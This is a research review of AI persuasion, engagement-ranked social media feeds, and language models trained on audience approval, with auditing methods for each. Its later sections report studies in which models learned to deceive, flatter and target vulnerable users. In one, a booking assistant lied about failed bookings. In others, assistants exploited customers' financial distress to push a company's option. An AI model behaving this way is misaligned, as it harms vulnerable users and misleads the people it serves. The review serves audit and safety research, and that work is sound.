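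The restriction changed length, speed and claims together, so it cannot show the effect of the claims separately. Two other results support the idea that the claims mattered. People's ratings of the AI's arguments and of how much they had learned fell by about 12 points out of 100, roughly twice as much as their ratings of how understood they felt or how much they enjoyed the conversation. In an analysis that included both words and claims, claims were more closely related to persuasion.

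Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the differences in persuasion. The comparison between the coached debaters and the restricted AI fits this pattern less well. Coaching added about 1.6 claims to the debaters' conversations, a 54% increase, which implies that they ended up making only four or five. The restricted AI made about 12 and was no more persuasive. Either each of the debaters' claims was more persuasive, or something else about their conversations persuaded people.

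The benefit per claim also seems to shrink as claims accumulate. If each claim were worth 0.30 points, the AI should have lost 7.5 points with 25 fewer claims, but it lost 4.2. This is only a rough check because the studies used different models and issues.

Information density explains changes in opinion much better than changes in behaviour. In the second petition experiment, facts about the issue were among the best ways to increase support for a petition but the worst way to get people to sign it. Hackenburg and colleagues also found no significant correlation between a strategy's effect on support and its effect on signing (r = 0.18), but they compared only eight strategies, so the 95% interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8. The result for facts is therefore better evidence that opinions and actions respond to different things.

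### Whether emotion had a fair test

None of the eight instructions in the 2025 experiments was designed to arouse a strong emotion. Storytelling came closest, but a story can be calm. The success of the factual instructions therefore doesn't show that emotional ones don't work.

Social proof did get a reasonable test. One instruction told the model to show that other people agreed, especially people who were similar to the user or important to them. The factual instruction beat the basic instruction to be persuasive by 2.29 points, and no other instruction, including the one to cite other people, gained more than 1.37. However, a model told only to be persuasive could also mention what other people thought, which would make the gain from social proof look smaller.

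The second petition experiment tested emotion more fairly. Its instructions called for vivid imagery and a sense of injustice, and people's ratings broadly confirmed that each strategy had activated its target. But empathy and outrage on behalf of caged pigs or poor children are very different from fear for one's own health. The models could also choose different facts for each strategy, and no strategy relied on social proof.

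In that experiment, the AI also changed opinions mainly among people who didn't already support the petition, and increased signing mainly among people who did. Emotional appeals might therefore push people to act on beliefs they already hold. A study that measured only belief shifts or recruited only opponents would miss this. The studies of emotional rewriting kept the facts much more constant, but they measured how convincing the arguments seemed, not changes in belief or behaviour.

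There is good current evidence that adding claims changes political opinions more than adding a mention of the majority does in short paid conversations. It is not yet known whether adding claims also works better than frightening people. Researchers could find out by running the two-by-two experiment with matched facts, with a modest fraction of the 76,977 people in the 2025 research.

### Whether the added claims were true

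Many of the claims added to make messages more factual were wrong. In the 2025 experiments, a search-enabled model rated 81% of all claims as more accurate than not. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share was 62% when it was instructed to concentrate on facts and 78% under the other instructions. GPT-4.5's share also fell when it was told to concentrate on facts, from 70% to 56% in one study and from 82% to 72% in another.

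The most persuasive combinations of model, instruction and training made 22.1 claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate. The average was 5.6 claims, with 16.0% inaccurate. That is six or seven inaccurate claims in a highly persuasive conversation and about one in a typical one.

False claims could be the reason these conversations persuaded people, or a by-product of making so many claims. Hackenburg and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. When they told one model to fabricate information, it didn't become more persuasive. But the instruction raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a very weak test of whether lying helps. Their better evidence is that, among conditions with the same total number of claims, those with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive.

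The later comparison is also consistent with false claims persuading people about as well as true ones. The total number of claims explained 89% of the differences between groups of persuaders, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. People were also very bad at telling true claims from false ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of 0.05 with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

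Auditors who measure arousal and social proof should also count the factual claims in each conversation and check a random sample of them, because users are unlikely to notice which ones are false.

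## Auditing social media feeds ranked for engagement

The experiments described so far tested messages that a person or a model wrote to persuade. The ranking system behind a social media feed instead selects and orders posts that other people wrote, so auditors have to compare its selection with what the user would otherwise have seen.

### How ranking can favour anger without anyone intending it

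An engagement-based ranking system predicts how likely a user is to react to a post in various ways. It multiplies each probability by a weight that the company has chosen, and adds up the results:

$$\text{score}=\sum_k w_k\,P(\text{reaction } k)$$

In April 2023, Twitter's system predicted ten kinds of reaction to a tweet, including reposting, replying and lingering on it for at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*). Twitter gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*).

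Take two posts about the sleep tablet, with invented probabilities. A user has a 5% chance of liking the calm one and a 0.2% chance of replying to it. For the alarming one, the chances are 2% and 1%. If a like has a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 27, the scores are:

$$0.05+27\times0.002=0.104\qquad 0.02+27\times0.01=0.29$$

The alarming post ranks far higher, although the user is less likely to react to it at all. A reply might even be a complaint that the post is nonsense. The system then trains on the new replies and predicts more of them for similar posts.

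A company can choose such weights for innocent reasons. Facebook once gave more weight to comments and reactions in a change it announced as "Bringing People Closer Together". *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (2021) found that posts about political opponents attracted particularly many comments and reactions, especially "angry" reactions.

People who write posts also adapt to the ranking. In *Clickbait vs. Quality*, Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024) model creators who can spend effort on quality or on tricks such as sensational wording. Both raise engagement, but tricks take less effort, and users skip a post if its tricks annoy them more than its quality pleases them. The model predicts that better posts contain more tricks, because users tolerate more from a good post. They found the same correlation in a set of tweets. A detector that removed every sensational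 post could therefore remove some of the best ones. In the model, ranking by engagement can also leave users worse off than recommending posts at random, though a model can't show how often this happens on real platforms.

### Comparing a feed with a baseline

An angry feed doesn't prove that the ranking system favours anger, because the user may have chosen to follow angry people. Amplification is the difference between the ranked feed and a baseline feed for the same user at the same time:

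$$\text{amplification}=\text{average in ranked feed}-\text{average in baseline feed}$$

Researchers can compare a ranked feed with a baseline feed, an approach that *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) calls "counterfactual feeds". The usual baseline is a chronological feed, which shows the latest posts from the accounts a user follows. Researchers can report the difference in standard deviations or as a percentage. For example, *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (2023) found that Twitter amplified far-left accounts by about 22% for far-left users who followed them, with a 95% interval from 5% to 43%.

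A chronological feed is not a neutral baseline, because it favours accounts that post often and includes accounts that the user discovered through the ranked feed. Subtracting this baseline from measurements of the ranked feed therefore removes some of the ranking system's past influence from the result.

Researchers have used three main designs to study these feeds. Milli and colleagues showed people posts from both feeds. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues reordered people's feeds as they browsed (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, 2024). Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned people a feed for several weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026).

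| Design | Study | Main strength | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Show posts from both feeds | Milli and colleagues: 806 users, February 2023 | Measures what the platform's own ranking adds | Misses effects that build up over time |
| Reorder a live feed | Piccardi and colleagues: 1,256 users, summer 2024 | Tests one kind of post during ordinary browsing | Does not measure what the platform's ranking adds |
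| Assign a feed for weeks | Gauthier and colleagues: 4,965 users, summer 2023 | Tests the effect of the whole ranking system on opinions | Cannot identify which posts caused the effect |

All three studied US users of Twitter, which became X in July 2023.

### Angrier tweets that users did not want

Milli and colleagues used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter would have shown each participant. At the same moment, they fetched the ten latest tweets from accounts the participant followed. Participants then rated all the tweets, mixed in random order, for the emotions each tweet's author expressed and the emotions they felt themselves.

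| Increase in the ranked feed, in standard deviations | Expressed in the tweet | Felt by the reader |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anger | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Anger, political tweets only | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| Anxiety | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Sadness | 0.22 | 0.09 |

If anger ratings followed a bell curve, an increase of 0.47 standard deviations would make the average ranked tweet angrier than about 68% of chronological tweets. For political tweets, the figure would be 77%. Labels from GPT-4 gave similar results, so the pattern does not depend only on how participants interpreted the tweets.

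Readers' emotions rose only about half as much as the emotions expressed in the text. The two columns use different standard deviations, so the comparison is rough, but an auditor who scored only the text would probably have overestimated how much the feed agitated readers.

After reading the ranked tweets, readers felt more of all four emotions in the survey, including happiness (by 0.12 standard deviations), and felt worse about their political opponents (by 0.17). Milli and colleagues had expected the ranked feed to make readers happier but less angry, because companies test whether their ranking systems bring users back.

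For each tweet, the survey also asked people whether they wanted to see others like it. They rated tweets from the ranked feed slightly higher overall than those from the chronological feed (by 0.06), but rated its political tweets lower (by 0.18). Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the platform. Time spent is therefore a poor guide to whether people want the political posts they are shown.

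Ranking posts by what people say they want can remove opposing views. When Milli and colleagues reordered each person's tweets this way, the top ten were less angry and less hostile, mostly because tweets from the other side had disappeared. Hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed about the same. The researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, so a platform with thousands might find civil posts from the other side that people would welcome.

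### Removing and adding hostile posts

Piccardi and colleagues tested whether such posts affect people as they browse. Their extension intercepted X's "For You" feed, and a language model checked political posts for eight signs of antidemocratic attitudes or partisan hostility, such as support for political violence. They counted a post as hostile if it showed at least four of these signs.

The extension left all feeds unchanged for three days, then altered the treatment groups' feeds for a week. In one experiment, with 727 people, it pushed hostile posts far down the feed. In the other, with 529 people, it added hostile posts taken from other participants' feeds. Each experiment had a control group whose feed was not altered.

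People reported how they felt in short surveys inside the feed. Removing hostile posts lowered anger by 5.05 points out of 100, and adding them raised it by 5.13. Sadness also fell and rose, by about 4 points each way, while calm and excitement did not change significantly. The emotional differences were no longer significant in a survey after the experiment.

Feelings towards the other party changed less but were still measurably different the day after the experiment. On a 100-point scale from cold to warm, removing hostile posts made people 2.1 points warmer, and adding them made people 2.5 points colder. Both 95% intervals came within 0.2 points of zero. Piccardi and colleagues compare these shifts to about three years of change in US polarisation, which may make them sound more durable than they are. Beckwith notes in *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X's feed can alter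 political attitudes*, a summary for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, that nobody knows whether the shifts last.

The symmetry of the effects is odd because the two treatments differed so much in size. At the start, participants saw about 158 posts a day, of which roughly 17 were hostile. One treatment cut exposure to hostile posts by 91%, or about 15 posts a day, while the other raised it by 23%, or about four. Each added post may have had a stronger effect, since the researchers chose posts that matched the participant's politics. The intervals are also wide enough that the real effects could differ considerably.

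The experiment is good evidence that hostile political posts make people angrier, at least briefly. It doesn't show that anger caused the colder feelings, because hostile posts also contain claims about what the other party has done. People who see fewer hostile posts also see fewer of these claims, some of which may be true.

### Whether hostility attracts engagement

Piccardi and colleagues also found that hostile political posts drew no more engagement than moderate ones. This weakens the case that ranking by engagement promotes hostility, but they point out that political posts of both kinds drew more engagement than other posts, so a system that promotes political posts will also promote hostile ones. About a third of the political posts in their participants' feeds were hostile.

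That explains why a ranked feed might contain more hostile posts, but not why its political posts would be angrier than those in a chronological feed, as Milli and colleagues found. One possible reason is that anger and hostility differ, since a furious post about train delays would have few or none of the eight signs. Another is that the ranking system had already filtered the posts. If it selects only posts with a high predicted score, the hostile and moderate posts it selects may attract similar engagement, even if hostility raised the scores of some of them. A fair comparison would include the posts the system left out.

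It is also uncertain whether removing hostility reduces engagement. The 2024 version of the study found no significant change in visits, likes, reposts or time spent, though people with less hostile feeds liked fewer posts (4.15%, compared with 4.96% for the others). In the version published in *Science* in 2025, people with less hostile feeds spent less time on X and gave fewer likes, according to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*. The reduction in engagement is therefore probably small but real. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, by the team behind a six-month experiment with alternative rankings, argues that engagement doesn't have to fall.

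### Seven weeks on an assigned feed

In 2023, X let all its users choose between the ranked "For You" feed and the chronological "Following" feed. Gauthier and colleagues paid participants to stay on one of the two, assigned at random, for about seven weeks. About three quarters had been using the ranked feed beforehand and the rest the chronological one, so the study tested the effects of both turning the ranking off and turning it on.

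Switching it on moved opinions in a conservative direction. Compared with people who stayed on the chronological feed, those who switched were:

- 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans considered important, such as immigration and crime
- 5.5 points more likely to consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable
- 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky

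The shift was 0.12 standard deviations on an index of all the questions about policy and current events. Switching the ranking off had no significant effect on these opinions. That test had about three times as many participants (3,759 compared with 1,206), so a small sample is unlikely to explain the result.

Gauthier and colleagues propose that the ranked feed has a lasting effect because it changes whom people follow. People who switched to it were more likely to start following conservative activists, so even their chronological feeds would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts. Someone who later turned the ranking off would keep seeing those posts.

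This explanation is plausible, but the study did not measure how long the opinions themselves lasted. The final survey came at the end of the seven weeks, when people who had switched were still supposed to be using the ranked feed. Also, people who had chosen the chronological feed before the study were older and better educated on average. The researchers adjusted for such traits, but these people may also have differed in unmeasured ways, such as in their desire for control.

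The opinion changes are also weak evidence about emotional arousal, because Gauthier and colleagues measured the politics and sources of posts, not how angry they were. The ranked feed showed 58% fewer posts from news organisations and 27% more from political activists, and either change could shift opinions without making anyone angry.

Social proof might have contributed too. The median post in the ranked feed had 933 likes, compared with 40 in the chronological feed. The experiment didn't vary the visible counts separately from the posts, so it can't show whether the counts mattered.

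### The null results on Facebook and Instagram

The main contrary evidence comes from a study that Andrew Guess and other academics ran with Meta during the 2020 US election. They replaced the ranked feeds of Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. The political content of the feeds changed substantially and people used the platforms less, but they detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes. Related studies of like-minded sources and reshared posts on Meta's platforms also found no effect on attitudes.

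Gauthier and colleagues argue that the Meta study tested only the effect of switching ranking off, which did not change opinions in their own study either. If people keep following the accounts they discovered through a ranked feed, researchers can learn little about the ranking's earlier effects by switching it off. This weakens the Meta result as evidence that ranking is harmless.

Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on hostility between parties when they switched on X's ranking. Piccardi and colleagues did find an effect, but they changed the number of hostile posts directly. Switching between feeds changes everything at once and may add some hostile posts while removing others. Together, the studies suggest that hostile posts can make people colder towards the other party, but that X's ranking in 2023 did not measurably do so over seven weeks.

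All these experiments could miss effects on the platform as a whole. Milli and colleagues point out that ranking also changes what people post. If politicians write angrier posts because the system promotes them, users with chronological feeds will see those posts too, and comparing the two groups won't reveal the harm.

### Replies to posts that clash with a user's values

Epstein and colleagues investigated why a feed might promote posts that conflict with what its users care about. In September and October 2024, they collected both feeds from 715 American users of X and had a language model label the posts for 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and security. They then compared the labels with the values each user claimed to hold.

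Posts from accounts that users followed tended to match the users' values, with an average correlation of 0.302, but the values that the ranking promoted correlated negatively with users' own (−0.150). The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.229) than for Republicans (−0.041), and in a replication the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

The researchers suspect that replies are responsible. People mostly liked and reposted posts that matched their values, but their replies showed almost no match, and Democrats' replies leaned slightly the other way (−0.070). Replies were only 6.8% of reactions, but if each counted 27 times as much as any other reaction, they would make up about two thirds of the weighted total. A user who often disagrees with a politician in replies could therefore be shown more of that politician's posts.

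The evidence for this loop is thin. The analysis of people's own behaviour used 961 reactions from 149 participants, probably including only about 65 replies. The study was also observational, and Epstein and colleagues say the mechanism still needs a causal test. Stanford University's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* overstates the findings by reporting that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. That claim does not fit the results for likes and reposts, and the study labelled values rather than outrage.

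In August 2026, Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, said that its ranking system no longer favours replies in the same way, as 404 Media reported in *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*. According to Bier, angry replies had been the largest cause of people seeing "ragebait", and X had cut it by an order of magnitude a month earlier by giving much more weight to predicted replies to friends' posts. His account supports the idea that replies contributed to the problem. It also means that the data from all four studies, collected between February 2023 and October 2024, may no longer describe X, let alone TikTok or Instagram.

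### Why amplified anger is not yet manipulation

Anger, like fear, can be justified, for example when a post reveals that a company hid a drug's side effects. None of the four studies measured whether the feed bypassed or weakened people's reasoning, as manipulation would.

The finding that people did not want the political tweets they received comes closest to showing manipulation, because it suggests that the system responded to impulses users would not endorse on reflection. But people may also say they don't want to see accurate bad news, and an unwelcome post doesn't necessarily impair their judgement.

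The studies also examined different parts of the process by which ranking might change opinions. Milli and colleagues found that ranking increased exposure to anger and that readers felt some of that anger. Piccardi and colleagues showed that hostile posts caused anger, and Gauthier and colleagues showed that a ranked feed changed opinions. Nobody has shown that ranking changes opinions by making readers angrier.

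A feed may also mislead people about what others think even if none of its posts makes a false claim about a majority. If it shows the 20 angriest posts out of 2,000, a reader may conclude that most people are furious. Researchers can test this by comparing users' estimates with the actual posts. *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (2026) describes a suitable design, in which researchers assigned Bluesky users to different feeds for eight weeks, collected about 20 million posts, and asked participants how much of the platform's content was toxic and how acceptable other users found such posts.

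Researchers could isolate the effect of anger by using a browser extension to replace some angry posts with calmer ones that report the same facts, have similar numbers of likes, and come from accounts with similar politics. They could then test whether people with the angrier feed changed their opinions more, and whether they became worse at telling strong arguments from weak ones.

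## Testing language models trained to win audience approval

A ranked feed can only choose among existing posts, but a developer can train a language model on what an audience likes so that it writes new posts, sales pitches or replies to suit that audience.

### The before-and-after test

Researchers can test what this training does in four steps.

1. Have a model write two responses to each of many prompts.
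2. Ask an audience which response it prefers.
3. Train a copy of the model to write like the preferred responses.
4. Give both versions new prompts, then compare how often each wins over the audience and how often each produces harmful content.

A good test also includes a second copy of the model, trained on randomly chosen responses. Extra training can change a model's writing regardless of what the audience likes, and the second copy shows how much.

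A short calculation explains how a cue can spread without anyone asking for it. Suppose a share $p$ of the model's responses contain a fear appeal. When only one response in a pair contains it, that response wins with probability $w$. The share of preferred responses with a fear appeal is then

$$p^2+2p(1-p)w,$$

which differs from the original share by

$$p(1-p)(2w-1).$$

If 10% of responses contain a fear appeal and it wins 60% of the mixed pairs, 11.8% of the preferred responses will contain one. If it wins fewer than half, training will make it rarer. The same audience can therefore push two models in opposite directions, because a cue may make one model's writing more appealing and spoil another's. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses this kind of shift for sycophancy, which it defines as endorsing a user's false belief when the prompt signals it. (RLHF, reinforcement learning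 from human feedback, is the standard way to train models on people's preferences.)

### Two models and three simulated markets

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, ran the before-and-after test on two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. The models wrote sales pitches for Amazon products, campaign statements for congressional candidates, and social media posts about news articles. El and Zou instructed them to stay faithful to the source.

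El and Zou used GPT-4o-mini to simulate an audience of 20 characters, who compared two messages, wrote down their thoughts and picked one. They trained each model on the majority's choices. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's thoughts. GPT-4o then checked the messages that each version wrote about 1,024 new products, candidates or articles. The table shows the share of messages GPT-4o flagged before and after training with text feedback.

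| Type of harm | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections: populism | 26.69% | 29.87% | 23.02% | 24.97% |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Social media: unsafe encouragement | 1.60% | 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.37% |

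Nine of the ten rates rose. The exception was disinformation in Llama's social media posts, which fell although the posts became slightly more popular.

El and Zou report that Qwen gained 7.5% in engagement on social media, meaning that the trained model won 57.5% of its contests with the untrained one, 7.5 percentage points more than an even split. The figure does not measure how many more likes its posts received.

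### What "188.6% more disinformation" means

The paper's most striking figure is that this gain came with 188.6% more disinformation. It is the relative change in Qwen's rate:

$$\frac{4.79-1.66}{1.66}\approx 1.886$$

Qwen's rate rose by about 3 percentage points, from roughly 17 to 49 posts in 1,024. More than 95% of the trained model's posts still passed the check. Llama's rate fell after training but remained higher than Qwen's.

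A percentage change from such a small starting number is also imprecise. A rough 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from about 70% to 400%. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained Qwen's rate was again 4.79%, but the untrained model's was 2.70%, so the increase was only 77.4%. The untrained model had learned from neither audience, so its two rates probably differ by chance.

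If 1.66% of Qwen's posts contained disinformation before training, and those posts won every pair in which the other post had none, only about 3.3% of the preferred posts would contain it. The trained model's rate was higher. Either the 1.66% measurement was unusually low, or training did more than copy a feature of winning posts, for example by teaching the model to invent more detail. Training a copy of the model on randomly chosen posts would help settle this, but El and Zou don't report doing so.

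The other headline figures also describe small absolute changes. The "14.0% more deceptive marketing" figure refers to Llama's sales pitches, of which about 23 in 1,024 were deceptive before the change and 27 after. Reliably detecting a difference that small would take around 36,000 pitches from each version. For social media disinformation, the 71.1% increase averages the relative changes across both models and both training methods, but the average rate rose only from 4.7% to 5.2%.

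The increase in populism is the best supported result, since it appeared in both models, with both training methods and both audiences. With the second audience, disinformation in elections did not change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly.

### What the probes and the human check measured

The disinformation probe used GPT-4o to check whether a message introduced any number missing from the source. It would catch a post that raised a bombing's death toll from 78 to 80, as one from Qwen or Llama did, but would miss an invented quotation. It would also flag a correct figure the model added from memory. The populism probe flagged charged phrases such as "take back" and "the system is broken". El and Zou checked each probe against human labels on only 20 examples, far too few to estimate how many flags are false alarms when the rate is 2%.

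Neither probe measured emotional arousal or social proof. Populist language is often angry, but both probes would miss a terrifying post without slogans or new numbers. They would also miss a made-up claim that everyone is buying a product.

El and Zou also tested whether real people preferred the trained model's writing. They showed 38 people pairs of product descriptions, one written by the trained Llama and the other by the untrained Llama. There were 49 pairs, and each person saw about half of them. People chose the trained model's description in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% it received from the simulated audience.

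That is encouraging evidence for the simulation, but weaker than the reported p-value of 0.00016 suggests. El and Zou treated all 925 choices as independent, although 19 people judged each pair. If choices about the same pair had a correlation of 0.2, the 925 choices would provide only as much information as about 200 independent ones, and the 95% interval would run from 49% to 63%. The survey also covered only sales, where Llama's misrepresentation had barely changed, so it can't show that people preferred the trained model's pitches because they were deceptive.

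### Adding measures of arousal and social proof

The test needs few changes to measure these cues. Researchers could have both versions answer the same new prompts, then compare their excess arousal (how much more arousing each answer is than a neutral rewrite) and their rates of unsupported consensus claims. Subtracting the change in the copy trained on random responses would leave the effect of the audience's preferences. The people scoring the answers shouldn't know which version wrote them.

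Researchers should also examine the pairs that the audience judged. Suppose answers that claimed the support of a made-up majority won 65% of the pairs in which only one answer made such a claim. The audience was then rewarding either the claim or something that often accompanies it. Researchers could test which by adding the same claim to otherwise identical answers. Testing each model version on about 1,140 prompts would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 4% in the share of answers with a given cue.

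### Models that learn which users to manipulate

Average results can hide manipulation aimed at a few users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In one setting, users asked a therapy chatbot about urges such as taking drugs. Most simulated users rewarded sensible advice, but some rewarded encouragement. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to identify them from their descriptions and encourage them, while still treating everyone else properly.

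Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity missed this behaviour. Adding safety examples to the training data didn't reliably stop it, though it improved the model's scores on those tests. Filtering out bad conversations sometimes produced subtler behaviour. For example, a booking assistant that had learned to lie about failed bookings instead learned to talk users out of travelling.

The experiment shows that training models to win approval can make them target susceptible users, but not that it usually does. Language models supplied the ratings, and the researchers made the susceptible users recognisable by having a model describe them as gullible or dependent.

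More recent work shows that current models can target vulnerable users, although it tests models instructed to pursue a goal, not models trained to win approval. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models a business goal that conflicted with the advice they would otherwise give. For example, an airline's assistant had to promote a $150 voucher to a customer who could get a $420 refund. Each customer message came in two versions, such as one saying money was extremely tight and one saying it was not an issue.

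Fourteen models pushed the company's option, and 12 of them used customers' distress or money troubles to do it. Among the nine open models, the goal increased exploitation of financial strain by 10.4 percentage points more than it increased use of the matched statement about having enough money. The difference was 6.7 points for distress. Customers who said they had nobody to talk to faced no extra exploitation. GPT-6.1 Sol pushed the company's option in at most 2.1% of its replies, so greater capability does not inevitably lead to targeting.

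The same matched messages would work in a before-and-after test. If $V$ is the rate of exploitation in replies to vulnerable users and $C$ is the rate in replies to the matched controls,

$$\text{targeting}=(V_{\text{after}}-V_{\text{before}})-(C_{\text{after}}-C_{\text{before}}).$$

If training raised $V$ from 2% to 9% and $C$ from 2% to 4%, it would have added 5 percentage points of targeting. Jiang and colleagues did not train their models on approval, so it is still unknown whether such training makes current models target people more.

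### What developers have disclosed

In the best-known case, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model on April 25, 2025 that flattered users and, by the company's account, also ended up "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

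OpenAI launched the model because automated tests looked good and the users who tried it seemed to like it, although some expert testers had felt that it was slightly off. Three days later, the company began withdrawing it. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the launch measured sycophancy. An A/B test, which randomly gives users one of two versions, is a poor safeguard against flattery if it measures approval, because the model's flattery was winning users' approval.

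This is strong evidence that a company can release such a model by accident, but weaker evidence about the cause, because OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. A *New York Times* investigation, as summarised by The Decoder, counted 50 mental health crises allegedly linked to ChatGPT, three of them fatal. Those cases can't show how much of the harm came from training on ratings.

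*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a cleaner experiment at Meta. The researchers trained a model to predict which responses from the Meta AI chatbot would receive a heart emoji. They then trained three versions of a chatbot, varying only the weight given to this prediction, and tested each on at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts | Responses containing "bye" |
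| --- | --- | --- |
| None | | 0.72% |
| Moderate | +9.7% | 2.0% |
| High | +28% | 2.8% |

Only about 0.1% of responses originally received a heart, so the 28% increase was about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 responses. The writing changed more noticeably, with the chatbot becoming more cheerful, using more exclamation marks and asking about half as many follow-up questions. People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, so the version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users who were still talking. Its helpfulness score fell by 16%.

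Hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship, where flattery could also do the most damage. But Han and colleagues did not measure flattery, pressure or users' beliefs. A more positive tone is a change in valence, and the exclamation marks are only a hint of higher arousal.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a later project at Meta that aimed at engagement itself, through 15 versions of a model for the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from trained annotators who ranked responses by how engaging they were. Seven of the eight versions tested after launch increased engagement, and the best increased engagement depth (how much active users engaged) by 19.4%. Over the project, the share of responses with positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60%.

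Nie and colleagues count that rise as an improvement in quality. It may be one, but their measures could not distinguish encouragement from flattery, and none covered fear, guilt or social proof. The team did track features such as length and emoji in preferred and rejected responses, to stop the model from exploiting them. Auditors could use the same tracking system for emotional pressure and claims that most people agree, with little extra work.

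### Training on likes and on engaging news

In *Characterizing AI Manipulation Risks in Brazilian YouTube Climate Discourse*, Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2025) trained one version of Llama 3 8B on the 10% of comments with the most likes and another on random comments. The second version is a control that El and Zou's experiment lacked. The real comments that most closely matched the first version's output averaged 7.25 likes, compared with 2.20 for the second version's.

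Those likes are predictions, because nobody posted the generated comments. A comment can resemble a popular one without becoming popular. The predictions are also less reliable for the version trained on likes, because its comments were less similar to their closest matches (0.79 compared with 0.89, where 1 is the maximum).

How the text changed is less clear. The generated comments moved away from typical comments and towards popular ones, and among real comments, emotional ones tended to get more likes. But both versions came from an "emotion" condition, and Dong and colleagues did not count emotional appeals in the generated comments. A separate model trained on extreme climate denial used more detail and more intense rhetoric, but the researchers had chosen its training comments for their extremity, so this is weak evidence about the effect of likes.

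A study of news articles provides better evidence of a side effect. *Balancing Engagement and Polarization* (Cheng, Ofek and Yoganarasimhan, 2025) trained Llama 3 8B to make *New York Times* articles more engaging, but this also made them more politically slanted. A version also trained to control slant still made the articles more engaging without significantly increasing their slant, partly by using less provocative language. Developers can therefore reduce the trade-off, at least for harms they think to measure. Language models and human raters judged how engaging the articles were, so the study doesn't show what readers would click.

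### Simulated and real audiences

Simulated audiences make these experiments affordable and avoid exposing vulnerable people to a model that may learn to exploit them. However, they are least reliable for testing emotional appeals and social proof. Language models tend to underrate emotional appeals and can give in to invented majorities, so a simulated audience could teach a model to use less fear and more social proof than a real audience would. El and Zou's simulated audience included Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, a fictional character whose preferences in electronics are hard to verify. El and Zou also point out that real customers may recognize false claims and punish them.

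Developers usually train on a model's prediction of real approval, which creates its own problems. Han and colleagues' predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the real rate of hearts across ten earlier chatbots, but none of those chatbots had been trained to get hearts. Training can teach a model to give responses that the predictor overrates. For the twelfth version of Meta's character model, a predictor trained on user conversations scored the new responses higher 70.7% of the time, yet engagement depth fell by 2.9%.

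A sensible compromise is to train on a simulated audience, then have real people compare the two versions' answers, including those with the most cues. These people should also rate their beliefs before and after reading.

### What an outside auditor would need

An auditor who wants to run the full test on a commercial model needs material that only the developer has:

- copies of the model from before and after the approval training
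- the responses that the audience compared or rated, including the ones that lost
- every reward signal and its weight, because a company may change several at once
- a random sample of the conversations used in training, with enough context to identify vulnerable users
- the results of A/B tests, including measures that played no part in the decision to launch

The conversations matter most for detecting targeting. Williams and colleagues argue that only the organisation that trains a model can test it on the kinds of users it learned from, because other test prompts may not trigger the behaviour. To protect privacy, the developer could run the auditor's software on its own servers and share only the counts.

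Random sampling is inefficient even with full access. Suppose a model manipulates 2% of users, and only in the 1% of conversations about personal crises. An auditor would need about 15,000 random conversations for a 95% chance of including at least one such case. A detector that wrongly flagged 5% of harmless conversations would produce about 750 false alarms, making the real case hard to find. Comparing the model's responses to matched messages from vulnerable and other users would reveal the problem much faster.

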